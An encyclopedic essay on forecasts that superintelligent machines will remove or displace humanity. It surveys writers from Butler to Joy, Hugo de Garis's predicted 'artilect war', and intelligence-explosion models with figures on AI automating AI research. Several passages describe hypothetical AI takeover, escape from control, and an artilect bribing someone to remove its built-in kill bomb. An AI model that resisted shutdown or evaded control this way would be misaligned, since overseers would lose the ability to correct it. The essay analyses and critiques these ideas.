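# Forecasts that superintelligent machines will remove or displace humanity, and the arguments behind them

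## What is being predicted

Some engineers, computer scientists and philosophers predict that people will build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that these machines will then remove or displace humanity. The usual name for such a machine is superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The forecasters disagree about what will happen to people. Some expect every human being to die. Others expect people to live on without power, or to drop slowly out of the work and decisions that now need them. A minority welcome the machines as humanity's heirs. Hugo de Garis, an engineer who built "artificial brains", expects billions to die in a war over whether to build superintelligent machines at all.

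The subject reached headlines and cable news in September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Zeteo reported in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This is Coxon's account of what colleagues think. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which prediction they have in mind.

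### From Butler to Joy

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied natural selection to clocks and steam engines, with machines selected for their usefulness to people, and concluded that people were "creating our own successors". The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme around 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would outstrip human thinking and at some stage take control, and pointed to Butler as a precedent. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), arguing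 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good did not mean this as a warning, and organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations includes the remark that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

Good had attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did not believe it would be. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 and would end the human era soon afterwards. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that extinction was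 the most frightening possibility, and imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger machines, some of them doing only signal processing. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to general readers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology as inventions that could copy themselves and escape control, and wondered whether his own work was helping to build humanity's replacement.

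These five writers forecast different outcomes for humanity. Butler predicted that people would live on as the machines' contented livestock, Turing that they would lose control, and Good that they would gain a brilliant servant. Vinge and Joy thought humanity might not survive.

### HLMI and superintelligence

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a different threshold from superintelligence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 to imagine that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could therefore exist while most people still had their jobs.

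A machine could meet one threshold without meeting the other. If it out-thought every scientist but could not wire a house, it would be superintelligent but not HLMI, because "every task" includes manual ones. Machines that did every task slightly better and more cheaply than human workers would be HLMI without being superintelligent. Grace and colleagues treated the step from HLMI to superintelligence as an open question, and asked separately how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years after HLMI.

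The abbreviation HLMI has a second meaning. AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for "human-level machine intelligence" and requires only that AI be better than humans at every cognitive task. This is an easier test because it leaves out physical work, so a date forecast under one definition does not apply to the other.

### Four predictions

Extinction is the death of every human being. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but can never regain control of their future. Gradual displacement is a slow loss of human influence, without any attack, as machines take over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this idea at length. Succession is the replacement of humanity by machines that someone regards as its rightful heirs.

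The table gives an invented example of each.

| Prediction | Example | Who is alive | Who decides | Did people consent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | An AI system with the wrong goals releases engineered diseases that kill everyone | No humans | Machines | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | AI systems seize armies and power grids, then feed and house people but block every attempt to regain control | Humans and machines | Machines | No |
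| Gradual displacement | Firms, courts and ministries hand decisions to AI one by one, until no human choice alters the result | Humans and machines, at least for a time | Machines, inside institutions that people still nominally run | To many of the steps, never to the whole |
| Succession | People stop having children and leave the Earth to machines they think of as descendants | Eventually only machines | Machines | Yes, in the version its advocates like; dissenters may get no say |

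Of these four, extinction and permanent disempowerment are end states. Gradual displacement is a way of reaching an end state, in contrast to takeover, a fairly abrupt seizure of control by AI systems against human wishes. Succession adds the judgement that the machines deserve to inherit.

One forecast can fall under several headings. In a passage Joy quotes, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a completely free market in which robot-run industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought taxes on the robots might postpone this for a long while. Everybody dies in this scenario without being attacked, so it is a forecast of extinction through gradual displacement. It is also a succession story, because Moravec thought of the robots as humanity's offspring.

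Much of the published evidence does not separate extinction from permanent disempowerment. In the preprint of the same survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects everyone to die and one who expects everyone to live under machine rule can give the same answer, and nobody can tell afterwards how much of the probability belongs to each outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "extinction doctrine" for a group of views that includes permanent disempowerment and covers both sudden takeover and a gradual ceding of control. The label is useful for grouping views, but some people in the group may be predicting disempowerment rather than extinction.

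### Two hard cases

In some forecasts, machines keep everyone safe, healthy and rich, but nobody can overrule them. Butler thought this would be rather pleasant. People would stand to machines as dogs and horses stand to people, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar modern scenario, which they call "relative disempowerment". People keep their wealth and purchasing power and output grows quickly, but a rising share of the economy serves the purposes of AI systems, until human wishes hardly affect where resources go. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level.

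By the definition above, the case is permanent disempowerment, however comfortable people are, because they can never again steer their own future. If they could dismiss their guardians but never wanted to, they would have delegated power rather than lost it. If one generation votes for guardians that no later generation can remove, only the first has consented. The case is harder to classify if people could switch the machines off but would starve if they did. The survey wording handles these distinctions badly, because each respondent has to decide whether a rich and healthy life under machine rule counts as "severe" disempowerment.

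Butler's reason for expecting kindness also does not apply to HLMI. In his letter to The Press, he argued that machines would look after people because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them. HLMI, by definition, could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including building machines, so it would not need people for this. Such machines might still be kind for some other reason.

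Scenarios in which some people use machines to gain power over everyone else are a separate category, because humanity as a whole would not lose power to the machines. Joy quotes one branch of an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people, in which a tiny elite controls the machines and most of humanity ends up with the status of "domestic animals". Amadori and colleagues identify a comparable forecast at the level of states, the "dominance doctrine", in which whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can overpower everyone else.

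Merging with machines is harder to classify. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would gain near-immortality by becoming one with robotic technology, and the computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Vinge thought that linking people closely to computers might be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch. Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human.

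The definitions work well enough for modest merging, since a person with an implant is still a living person, and humanity has not gone extinct if everyone has one. They fail for complete merging, where the body is gone and a program carries on with the memories. Observers who believe the program is the same person will say that nobody died, while those who believe it is a copy will say that everybody died, and will call the result succession if they approve of the copies and extinction if they do not. These observers could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about personal identity, which no forecast of what machines will be able to do can resolve. The merged may also outcompete everyone else for land and work, which would be displacement whatever one thinks about identity.

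### How present AI systems come about, and what they can do

Engineers train present-day AI systems rather than programming them line by line. They set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and have it guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. After enough rounds, the network can translate, answer questions and write software, though nobody wrote instructions for these tasks. In further training, people compare the network's answers, and the procedure pushes it towards the kind they prefer. The network also attempts problems with checkable solutions, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

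El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast older hand-coded programs, whose workings anyone could read, with models that their makers have "cultivated". The makers can inspect every number in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane caution that this opacity reflects the complexity of the network and does not prove that it has a mind or a strategy. That is true, but opacity also makes it harder to show that a model has no strategy.

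In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams. Given a goal, they operate a computer and work for long stretches. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 had expected to take 27 years. People still direct and review much of what these systems do, and AI has not crossed the threshold for either HLMI or superintelligence.

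### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that takeover is likely. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would destroy humanity. This forecast applies only if someone builds such an AI, so a reader who expects governments to prevent superintelligence could accept the whole argument and still expect to live. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that the book neglects technical limits, and in particular that no existing system had been observed improving itself on its own. Their objection has quickly become less convincing, because AI now does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, although people supervise the work.

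Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, regards the risk as serious but uncertain. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Someone can see a meaningful risk and still think that things will probably turn out fine.

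Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition alone could push people out of the economy, culture and government, even if no AI system seeks power. They also argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. They call it a substantial risk but not a certainty.

Moravec, for example, welcomes succession, and he titled his 1988 book about intelligent robots *Mind Children*. Joy read Moravec's later work and accepted much of the forecast but strongly objected to welcoming it, insisting that such robots "would in no sense be our children".

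Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the forecasts are wrong about both the danger and the dates. His prediction for human-level AI, the 2040s or beyond, is the latest of the seven that El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list. Amadori and colleagues call a broader family of such views the "replacement doctrine", a confusing name here because it refers to AI replacing human labour, not the human species. On this view, people still own and buy things, and civilisation continues. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), the journalist Natasha Lennard makes a different complaint, which could be true even if the forecasts were correct. She argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich.

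## Hugo de Garis and the predicted war over building superior machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains and warning people about the consequences of success. He calls a machine vastly more intelligent than people an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He predicts that late in this century people will fight each other in a world war over whether to build artilects, and that the war will kill billions. He expects the war to start from fear that artilects might exterminate humanity, which he treats as a separate risk of unknown size.

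De Garis first made the case at length in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989 for a philosophy journal. A book-length draft, *The Artilect War* (2001), followed, and the book was published in 2005. A 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, condenses the book's argument. The core argument stays the same throughout, but some important details change.

### From 16 neurons to 75 million

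De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked in the computer industry in Brussels, and returned to university at 40 for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. He developed neural networks with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. As de Garis describes it, each network had 16 artificial neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as 8 binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. The program started with random strings, used each network to drive a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measured how far they walked. It then copied the strings of the best walkers, flipped a few digits, swapped pieces between strings, and deleted the failures. After enough rounds, a network that nobody had designed could make the legs walk. De Garis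 usually did not try to find out how his networks worked.

From 1993, at a research laboratory in Kyoto, de Garis set out to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. For this project, the engineer Michael Korkin built the CAM-Brain Machine around reprogrammable chips. It could evolve a module of up to about 1,000 neurons in seconds and had memory for 64,000 modules, or about 75 million neurons. Four of these machines existed by early 2001, at about $500,000 each. But the modules did not always evolve as intended, and de Garis had yet to wire thousands of them into a working brain. "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off," he admitted. He moved to a Brussels laboratory that soon went bankrupt, then to Utah State University, and then to China, where he won a grant of 3 million yuan for a brain of 15,000 modules. He retired in 2010.

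Correspondents often asked de Garis why he went on building the things he warned about. He answered that he wanted artilects to exist and thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built them, but that the public should have the chance to say no. He hoped his work as a brain builder would make the warning more credible, though it gives him some authority on evolving circuits and very little on how wars start.

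### The argument in six steps

1. Physics allows machines with trillions of times the brain's processing capacity, and neuroscience will show how to make them intelligent.
2. Commercial and military rivalry makes their development very hard to stop.
3. Nobody can be sure how artilects would treat people.
4. Humanity splits into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
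5. The Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, and the Cosmists see the attack coming.
6. Both sides have late-21st-century weapons, so billions die.

Only the third step is about what artilects might do to people, and there de Garis claims that their behavior is uncertain, not that they would be hostile. In 2001 he wrote that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote", but that it was "almost certain" that the dispute over building them would lead to a major war. He called this war between humans an "artilect war", and used "species dominance war" for a war between humans and artilects, which he gave humans no chance of winning.

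### Counting switches

De Garis's hardware argument begins with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. From this trend he projected that memory would store one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such memory was on sale by then. An object the size of an apple contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would make 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ switches a second. De Garis used that figure in 2001 and rounded it up to 10⁴⁰ in 2008.

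Circuits this dense would explode if they worked like ordinary ones. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which destroys information and so releases heat. De Garis therefore relies on reversible computing, in which each gate has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information. In principle such circuits produce no heat, so engineers could stack them in three dimensions and build computers the size of asteroids.

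For the brain, he takes 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, with each connection carrying at most about 10 bits a second.

| | Bits per second | Compared with a brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The multiplication is correct, but it measures switching rather than intelligence. A device that only flipped its bits back and forth would exceed the brain by the same factor of 10²⁴ and could not add two numbers. De Garis more or less concedes this by beginning the prediction of godlike machines with "If the artilect can be made intelligent", and by noting that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but nowhere near intelligent by human standards.

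His own earlier figures suggest a much smaller gap. In 2001 de Garis allowed a trillion bits for accurately simulating one neuron, though he thought this might be overkill, and put the brain at 10¹⁰ neurons. A simulated brain would then need 10²² bits, and a hand-held device with 10²⁴ atoms would have room for about a hundred such brains. If each ran a million times faster than a living brain, which is roughly how much faster electronic signals travel than nerve signals, the advantage would be about 10⁸. That is still enormous, but 16 powers of ten below the figure in the table.

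De Garis also thought quantum computing would make his numbers far too small, reasoning that a quantum computer with N bits can handle 2ᴺ cases at once. This overstates what such machines do, because reading out the result yields only one answer, and the known exponential speed-ups apply only to particular kinds of problem.

The war forecast does not depend on numbers this large. De Garis calculated that a mind no better than a human one, but a million times faster, could do four years of doctoral study in about 30 seconds. A Terran who believed only that would have ample reason to be afraid. The weak point is the assumption that someone can turn the switching into thought.

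### Why nobody stops it, and why nobody can be sure

De Garis argues that once homes and offices depend on artificial brains, millions of people will depend on the industry for their livelihoods, and its owners will fight any ban. He thinks the military pressure will be even stronger. In 1989 he had in mind powers that dared not let the "other side" build smarter robot soldiers, and by 2001 the rivals he had in mind were the United States and China. He expected public opposition to drive the work into secret laboratories. Researchers who became alarmed would resign, leaving behind those who did not mind, and he imagined military employers eventually screening applicants for Cosmist opinions.

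De Garis's claim that nobody can predict an artilect's behaviour comes from his engineering. He believed that a brain with 10¹⁵ connections was too complicated to design, so builders would have to evolve it by the same cycle of mutation, testing and selection that got the stick legs to walk. Because they would select circuits only by score, engineers would know that a circuit performed well but not why, and could not work out from its structure how it would treat people. Testing each machine at the factory would not solve this problem, because a machine of human intelligence might get out of control during the test.

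One reader proposed building respect for humanity into the machines' basic software, as in the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. De Garis replied that random mutations would alter the circuits that enforced it, and that a clever enough machine could remove them. Another reader suggested putting a bomb inside every artilect. De Garis thought this might work for an isolated machine, but that nobody could destroy an intelligent network without ruining the people who depended on it. He also thought an artilect that knew about its bomb might bribe someone to remove it, perhaps by offering a cure for cancer.

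Engineers today train their networks instead of evolving them, but they still cannot reliably predict how the networks will behave. De Garis's conclusion that a disaster cannot be ruled out therefore still holds, although his reason for it does not. But that conclusion is far from enough reason to expect a disaster. De Garis gets from one to the other by assuming that Terrans will accept only zero risk, a standard people rarely apply. They might apply it to extinction, but his argument also requires them to kill to enforce it.

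### Would a machine rewrite its own values?

The 1989 essay makes a more ambitious argument, that survival might be the only standard left to an artilect that rewrites itself. De Garis reasons that any machine is a finite physical object, so its chain of self-control has a top. Higher parts control lower ones, but nothing else in the machine judges the structures at the highest level. If the artilect rewrites those structures, it has no obvious way to tell whether the new version is better. In biology, the test of a change is whether it helps its carriers survive, and de Garis thinks it "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to that test. Their "moral circuits" might then change, and if materials ran short, they might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species, meaning people.

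But the artilect does have a standard for making the decision, which is the set of values it holds at the time. A machine that cared above all about keeping people healthy, and could rewrite itself to care above all about its own survival, would consider whether the rewrite was good for people's health. It probably would not be, since the rewritten machine would no longer be trying to keep people healthy, so the machine would not make the change. It can use its top-level values to judge a change to those same values, without needing a higher level. De Garis needs some such standard himself, since he has artilects experimenting on themselves and keeping "the more successful results", which requires a measure of success.

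A weaker version of the argument holds up. A machine might misjudge a change to circuits it did not fully understand and lose its values by accident. And if many artilects made imperfect copies of themselves and competed for materials, the best survivors would become the most common, whatever their original values. De Garis imagines such a population and worries that the offspring of failed experiments would refuse to be "terminated". He suggests that artilects could limit the experiments, replace old versions with new ones, or migrate into space. But this kind of evolution requires competition and poor control over copying errors. A single artilect that carefully checked every change might keep its values indefinitely, whether those values were good or bad for people.

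### The first strike

De Garis's argument that the quarrel would lead to a massacre depends on timing. He gives the Terrans at least an even chance of defeating human Cosmists but no chance against finished artilects, so they would have to act before any artilects are built. They would consider the deaths of a few million Cosmists minor compared with the survival of billions of people. The Cosmists would understand this reasoning and arm themselves.

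De Garis argues that cyborgs could not stay neutral. He calculates that artilect material the size of a grain of sugar would outperform the brain around it by a factor of trillions, so a baby with such an implant would spend almost none of its mental capacity on human thoughts. Terrans would regard the baby as an "artilect in human disguise". He also uses this argument to answer people who hoped that everyone could avoid the conflict by merging with machines, which he says would work only if everyone merged at the same rate.

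De Garis tells the story of the war in two different ways. In the 2001 version, something goes wrong first, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or a weapons network acting on its own. Governments ban further development, and a few hundred Cosmists, posing as a mining company or a religious order, move to an asteroid, where they build artilects and a weapon better than anything on Earth. The Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other, and war eventually begins. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize the world government in a coup and begin a purge, and the Cosmists hit back.

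That second story undermines his account of why nobody can stop artilects. In that account, the military pressure comes from rival states with no higher authority to restrain them, but de Garis also thinks a global government is likely by the middle of the century. If that government were strong enough to be worth seizing, it might also be able to enforce a ban on artilects without a purge.

How easily a ban could be enforced also depends partly on how easy artilects are to build. De Garis says that a ban might require a police state if one person with nanotechnology could make an artilect in a basement. If the work needs large, unusual facilities, inspectors can look for them. His asteroid story assumes that individuals will probably not have the equipment, which is why the Cosmists need an organisation. So far the strongest AI systems have come from very large data centres, which would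 make policing easier, although cheaper methods could change that.

De Garis was less certain of the war than he sounded in his summaries. He listed eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe and concluded that none was very probable. But in one, which he called "definitely a plausible scenario", people gradually get used to artilects, which then ignore them and leave the planet. In another, which he wrote "might just be the one that happens in reality", the Cosmists escape into deep space and their artilects go off to explore the universe. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a war that is almost certain. His main objection to the peaceful endings was that Terran leaders would never tolerate the risk, and he supported this mostly with analogies, such as a householder shooting a burglar and Stalin's willingness to lose soldiers on the way to Berlin.

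### From one million dead to billions

De Garis estimates the war's death toll by extending a graph of deaths in past wars. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and continues the curve to "billions" for a war late in this century. He calls this "gigadeath".

Between 1815 and 1945, the death toll of major wars grew by a factor of 50 to 100. If it kept growing at the same rate until 2090, it would reach about 4 billion starting from the lower figure for the Second World War, or about 17 billion starting from the higher one. The second number is well above any mainstream projection of the world's population, so the trend is not a reliable guide to the toll of the next war.

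Three wars are also very few to draw a curve through, and the result depends on which wars are chosen. The graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and, by many historians' estimates, killed 20 million people or more. If it is included, the toll hardly rises between the 1860s and 1918. The graph also stops at 1945, although no war since then has come close to the death toll of the Second World War.

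Researchers who study the statistics of war disagree about what that quiet period means. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), analysed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that both the violence of the world wars and the long peace afterwards could have come from a process that never changed. On Clauset's estimate, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. Neither result supports a steadily rising curve. Clauset's result is compatible with another very large war, though, and a general war fought with nuclear weapons, followed by famine, could plausibly kill billions. De Garis would have had a stronger argument if he had relied on the weapons rather than the graph, although that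 would still show only how deadly such a war could be, not how likely it is.

### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to vote yes (Cosmists) and 90% to vote no (Terrans), but the votes split around 50/50, sometimes 60/40 or 40/60. At first he suspected that people new to the subject were voting more or less at random. He tried describing the horrors of gigadeath more vividly and arguing the Terran case more forcefully, but the votes stayed close to even. He concluded that the question divides people deeply, and argued in 2008 that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

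The votes are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. People who attend a talk on artificial brains are not representative of humanity, and they had just listened to a speaker who wanted artilects built. De Garis does not say how many audiences he polled or how many people voted. Raising a hand also takes no commitment, and the voters were not asked whether they would kill or die for their position.

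His own interpretation of the result also makes war seem less likely. He reported that most people were torn, as he was, and people who can see both sides are unlikely to become fanatics. He also expected that "when push really comes to shove" most people would become Terrans. In that case the even split in the lecture hall would not last, and a small Cosmist minority would face almost everyone else, rather than half the world. That minority could still do terrible damage with a good enough weapon.

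### Critics

De Garis tried to interest the philosopher Peter Singer in writing a book on the ethics of artilects. By de Garis's account, Singer replied that he was unsure where to place him between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time". An internet newsletter called him a "bona fide technoquack". The scholar of religion Robert Geraci later interpreted de Garis's forecast as a religious apocalypse.

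Chris Malcolm, often cited as a critic, had a broader target. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) set out to collect arguments against the idea that robots or other superintelligent machines will supersede people, and was surprised that so many well-educated people took such "silly" ideas seriously. If Malcolm is right, the Terrans have nothing to fear. An artilect war would still be possible, because people have fought over dangers that were not real, but it would be difficult to keep up for decades if the machines never became threatening.

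Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, did not share Malcolm's scepticism about superior machines, whatever he thought of a war between Cosmists and Terrans. A remark by Warwick often appears beside Malcolm's as though the two agreed, but Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's, recalls that Warwick's 1997 book *March of the Machines* made a prediction very similar to the warning that machines would supersede humans. Warwick noted that robots already had the brain power of an insect, and expected robots with the brain power of a cat to follow.

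De Garis said the objection that made him think the most came from a reader, who argued that before a war can start, people have to notice intelligent machines, argue about them, form parties and arm. If machines go from the first signs of intelligence to far beyond human ability in a couple of years, the question will be settled before Cosmists and Terrans can fight over it. De Garis agreed. He called this interval the "climbing time" and wrote that there would be no artilect war if it was less than about five years. He expected it to last at least ten years, and probably decades, because the brain is so hard to understand, and he did not expect it to begin before about 2030. AI systems that prove long-open mathematical theorems in 2026 are ahead of that schedule, and they were built without neuroscience first explaining the brain. By his reasoning, faster progress makes a war among humans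 less likely but still leaves people facing the artilects.

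## Whether machines could become far more intelligent than people

Nearly every forecast that machines will remove or displace humanity assumes they can become far more intelligent than people. De Garis tried to establish this by calculating how fast atoms could switch, but that did not show how anyone would turn the switching into thought. Most other forecasters rely on Good's idea that machines will design more intelligent machines.

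People often confuse the claim that machines will eventually far exceed the best humans with the claim that this will happen abruptly, through an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI in a feedback loop, so progress speeds up sharply. The evidence that machines will surpass people is considerably stronger than the evidence that they will do so abruptly.

### Good's argument

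1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

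Good left the fourth step implicit, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The first three steps are hard to dispute only because they assume a machine that is already far cleverer than anyone, so they give no reason to think people can build one. Modern versions of the argument start with a less capable machine, an AI that does AI research about as well as people do.

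The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input runs short.

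### When progress speeds up

Whether the improvements shrink or grow is a question about rates, and economists have a standard equation for it. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research drives technology, and Ord and others have since applied it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^l

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is research effort, and the exponent l is the return to that effort. At l = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

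While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a speed of A^(1+l−b) and a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(l−b). That rate rises as the software improves only if l is greater than b. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−l) times as long as the one before.

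The table works this out for l = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | The same | 1.19 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 4.8 years |
| Time to a thousandfold improvement | 5.8 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| Time to a millionfold improvement | 7.2 years | 20 years | 164 years |

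With b = 0.8, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 7.7 years. Software cannot become infinitely good, so some limit must slow progress before then. One possible limit is the time each round of improvement takes. The thirtieth doubling would have to take less than a week, but Ord estimates that designing better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, takes months. He proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero. If the rounds stop getting shorter, he thinks progress could plausibly settle into very fast but steady exponential growth and later level off. That could still be a very large change.

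A thousandfold rise in A means that the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI workers of the same quality, not that the workers are more intelligent. Ord calls this increase in workers a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workers could also try to make their successors smarter.

### How much of the research AI does

AI does a quickly growing share of AI research, though not yet all of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human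 workday. People still set the broad direction and approve the expensive or risky steps.

The effect on speed is smaller than these shares suggest. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). This is partly because the slowest stage limits the overall pace. If AI finishes nine tenths of a job instantly and people need as long as before for the remaining tenth, the job goes only ten times faster. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for human input. Automating the last steps could therefore bring the largest jump in speed, so today's modest speed-up is a poor guide to what would happen if companies removed people from the process altogether.

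Outsiders can test only a little of this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. The exercise is good evidence that AI can carry out the routine steps of building AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI can find the new ideas needed to build a better successor.

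AI researchers take the possibility seriously but disagree about how far machine intelligence will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said that academics had not seen the progress inside the companies, and sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviewers had invited 182 people and recruited partly through publications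 on self-improvement, so the counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole.

Some of the interviewees had expected AI to progress from software tasks that take a person an hour or two to research projects that take 40 hours or more, and offered this as a milestone. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview model outperformed human researchers on some optimisation problems that the researchers had up to 40 hours to work on, although models still did badly at complex debugging.

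### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They started with the return to research, l divided by b. When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been growing by about a factor of three a year, so the ratio is about one, which puts AI software almost exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

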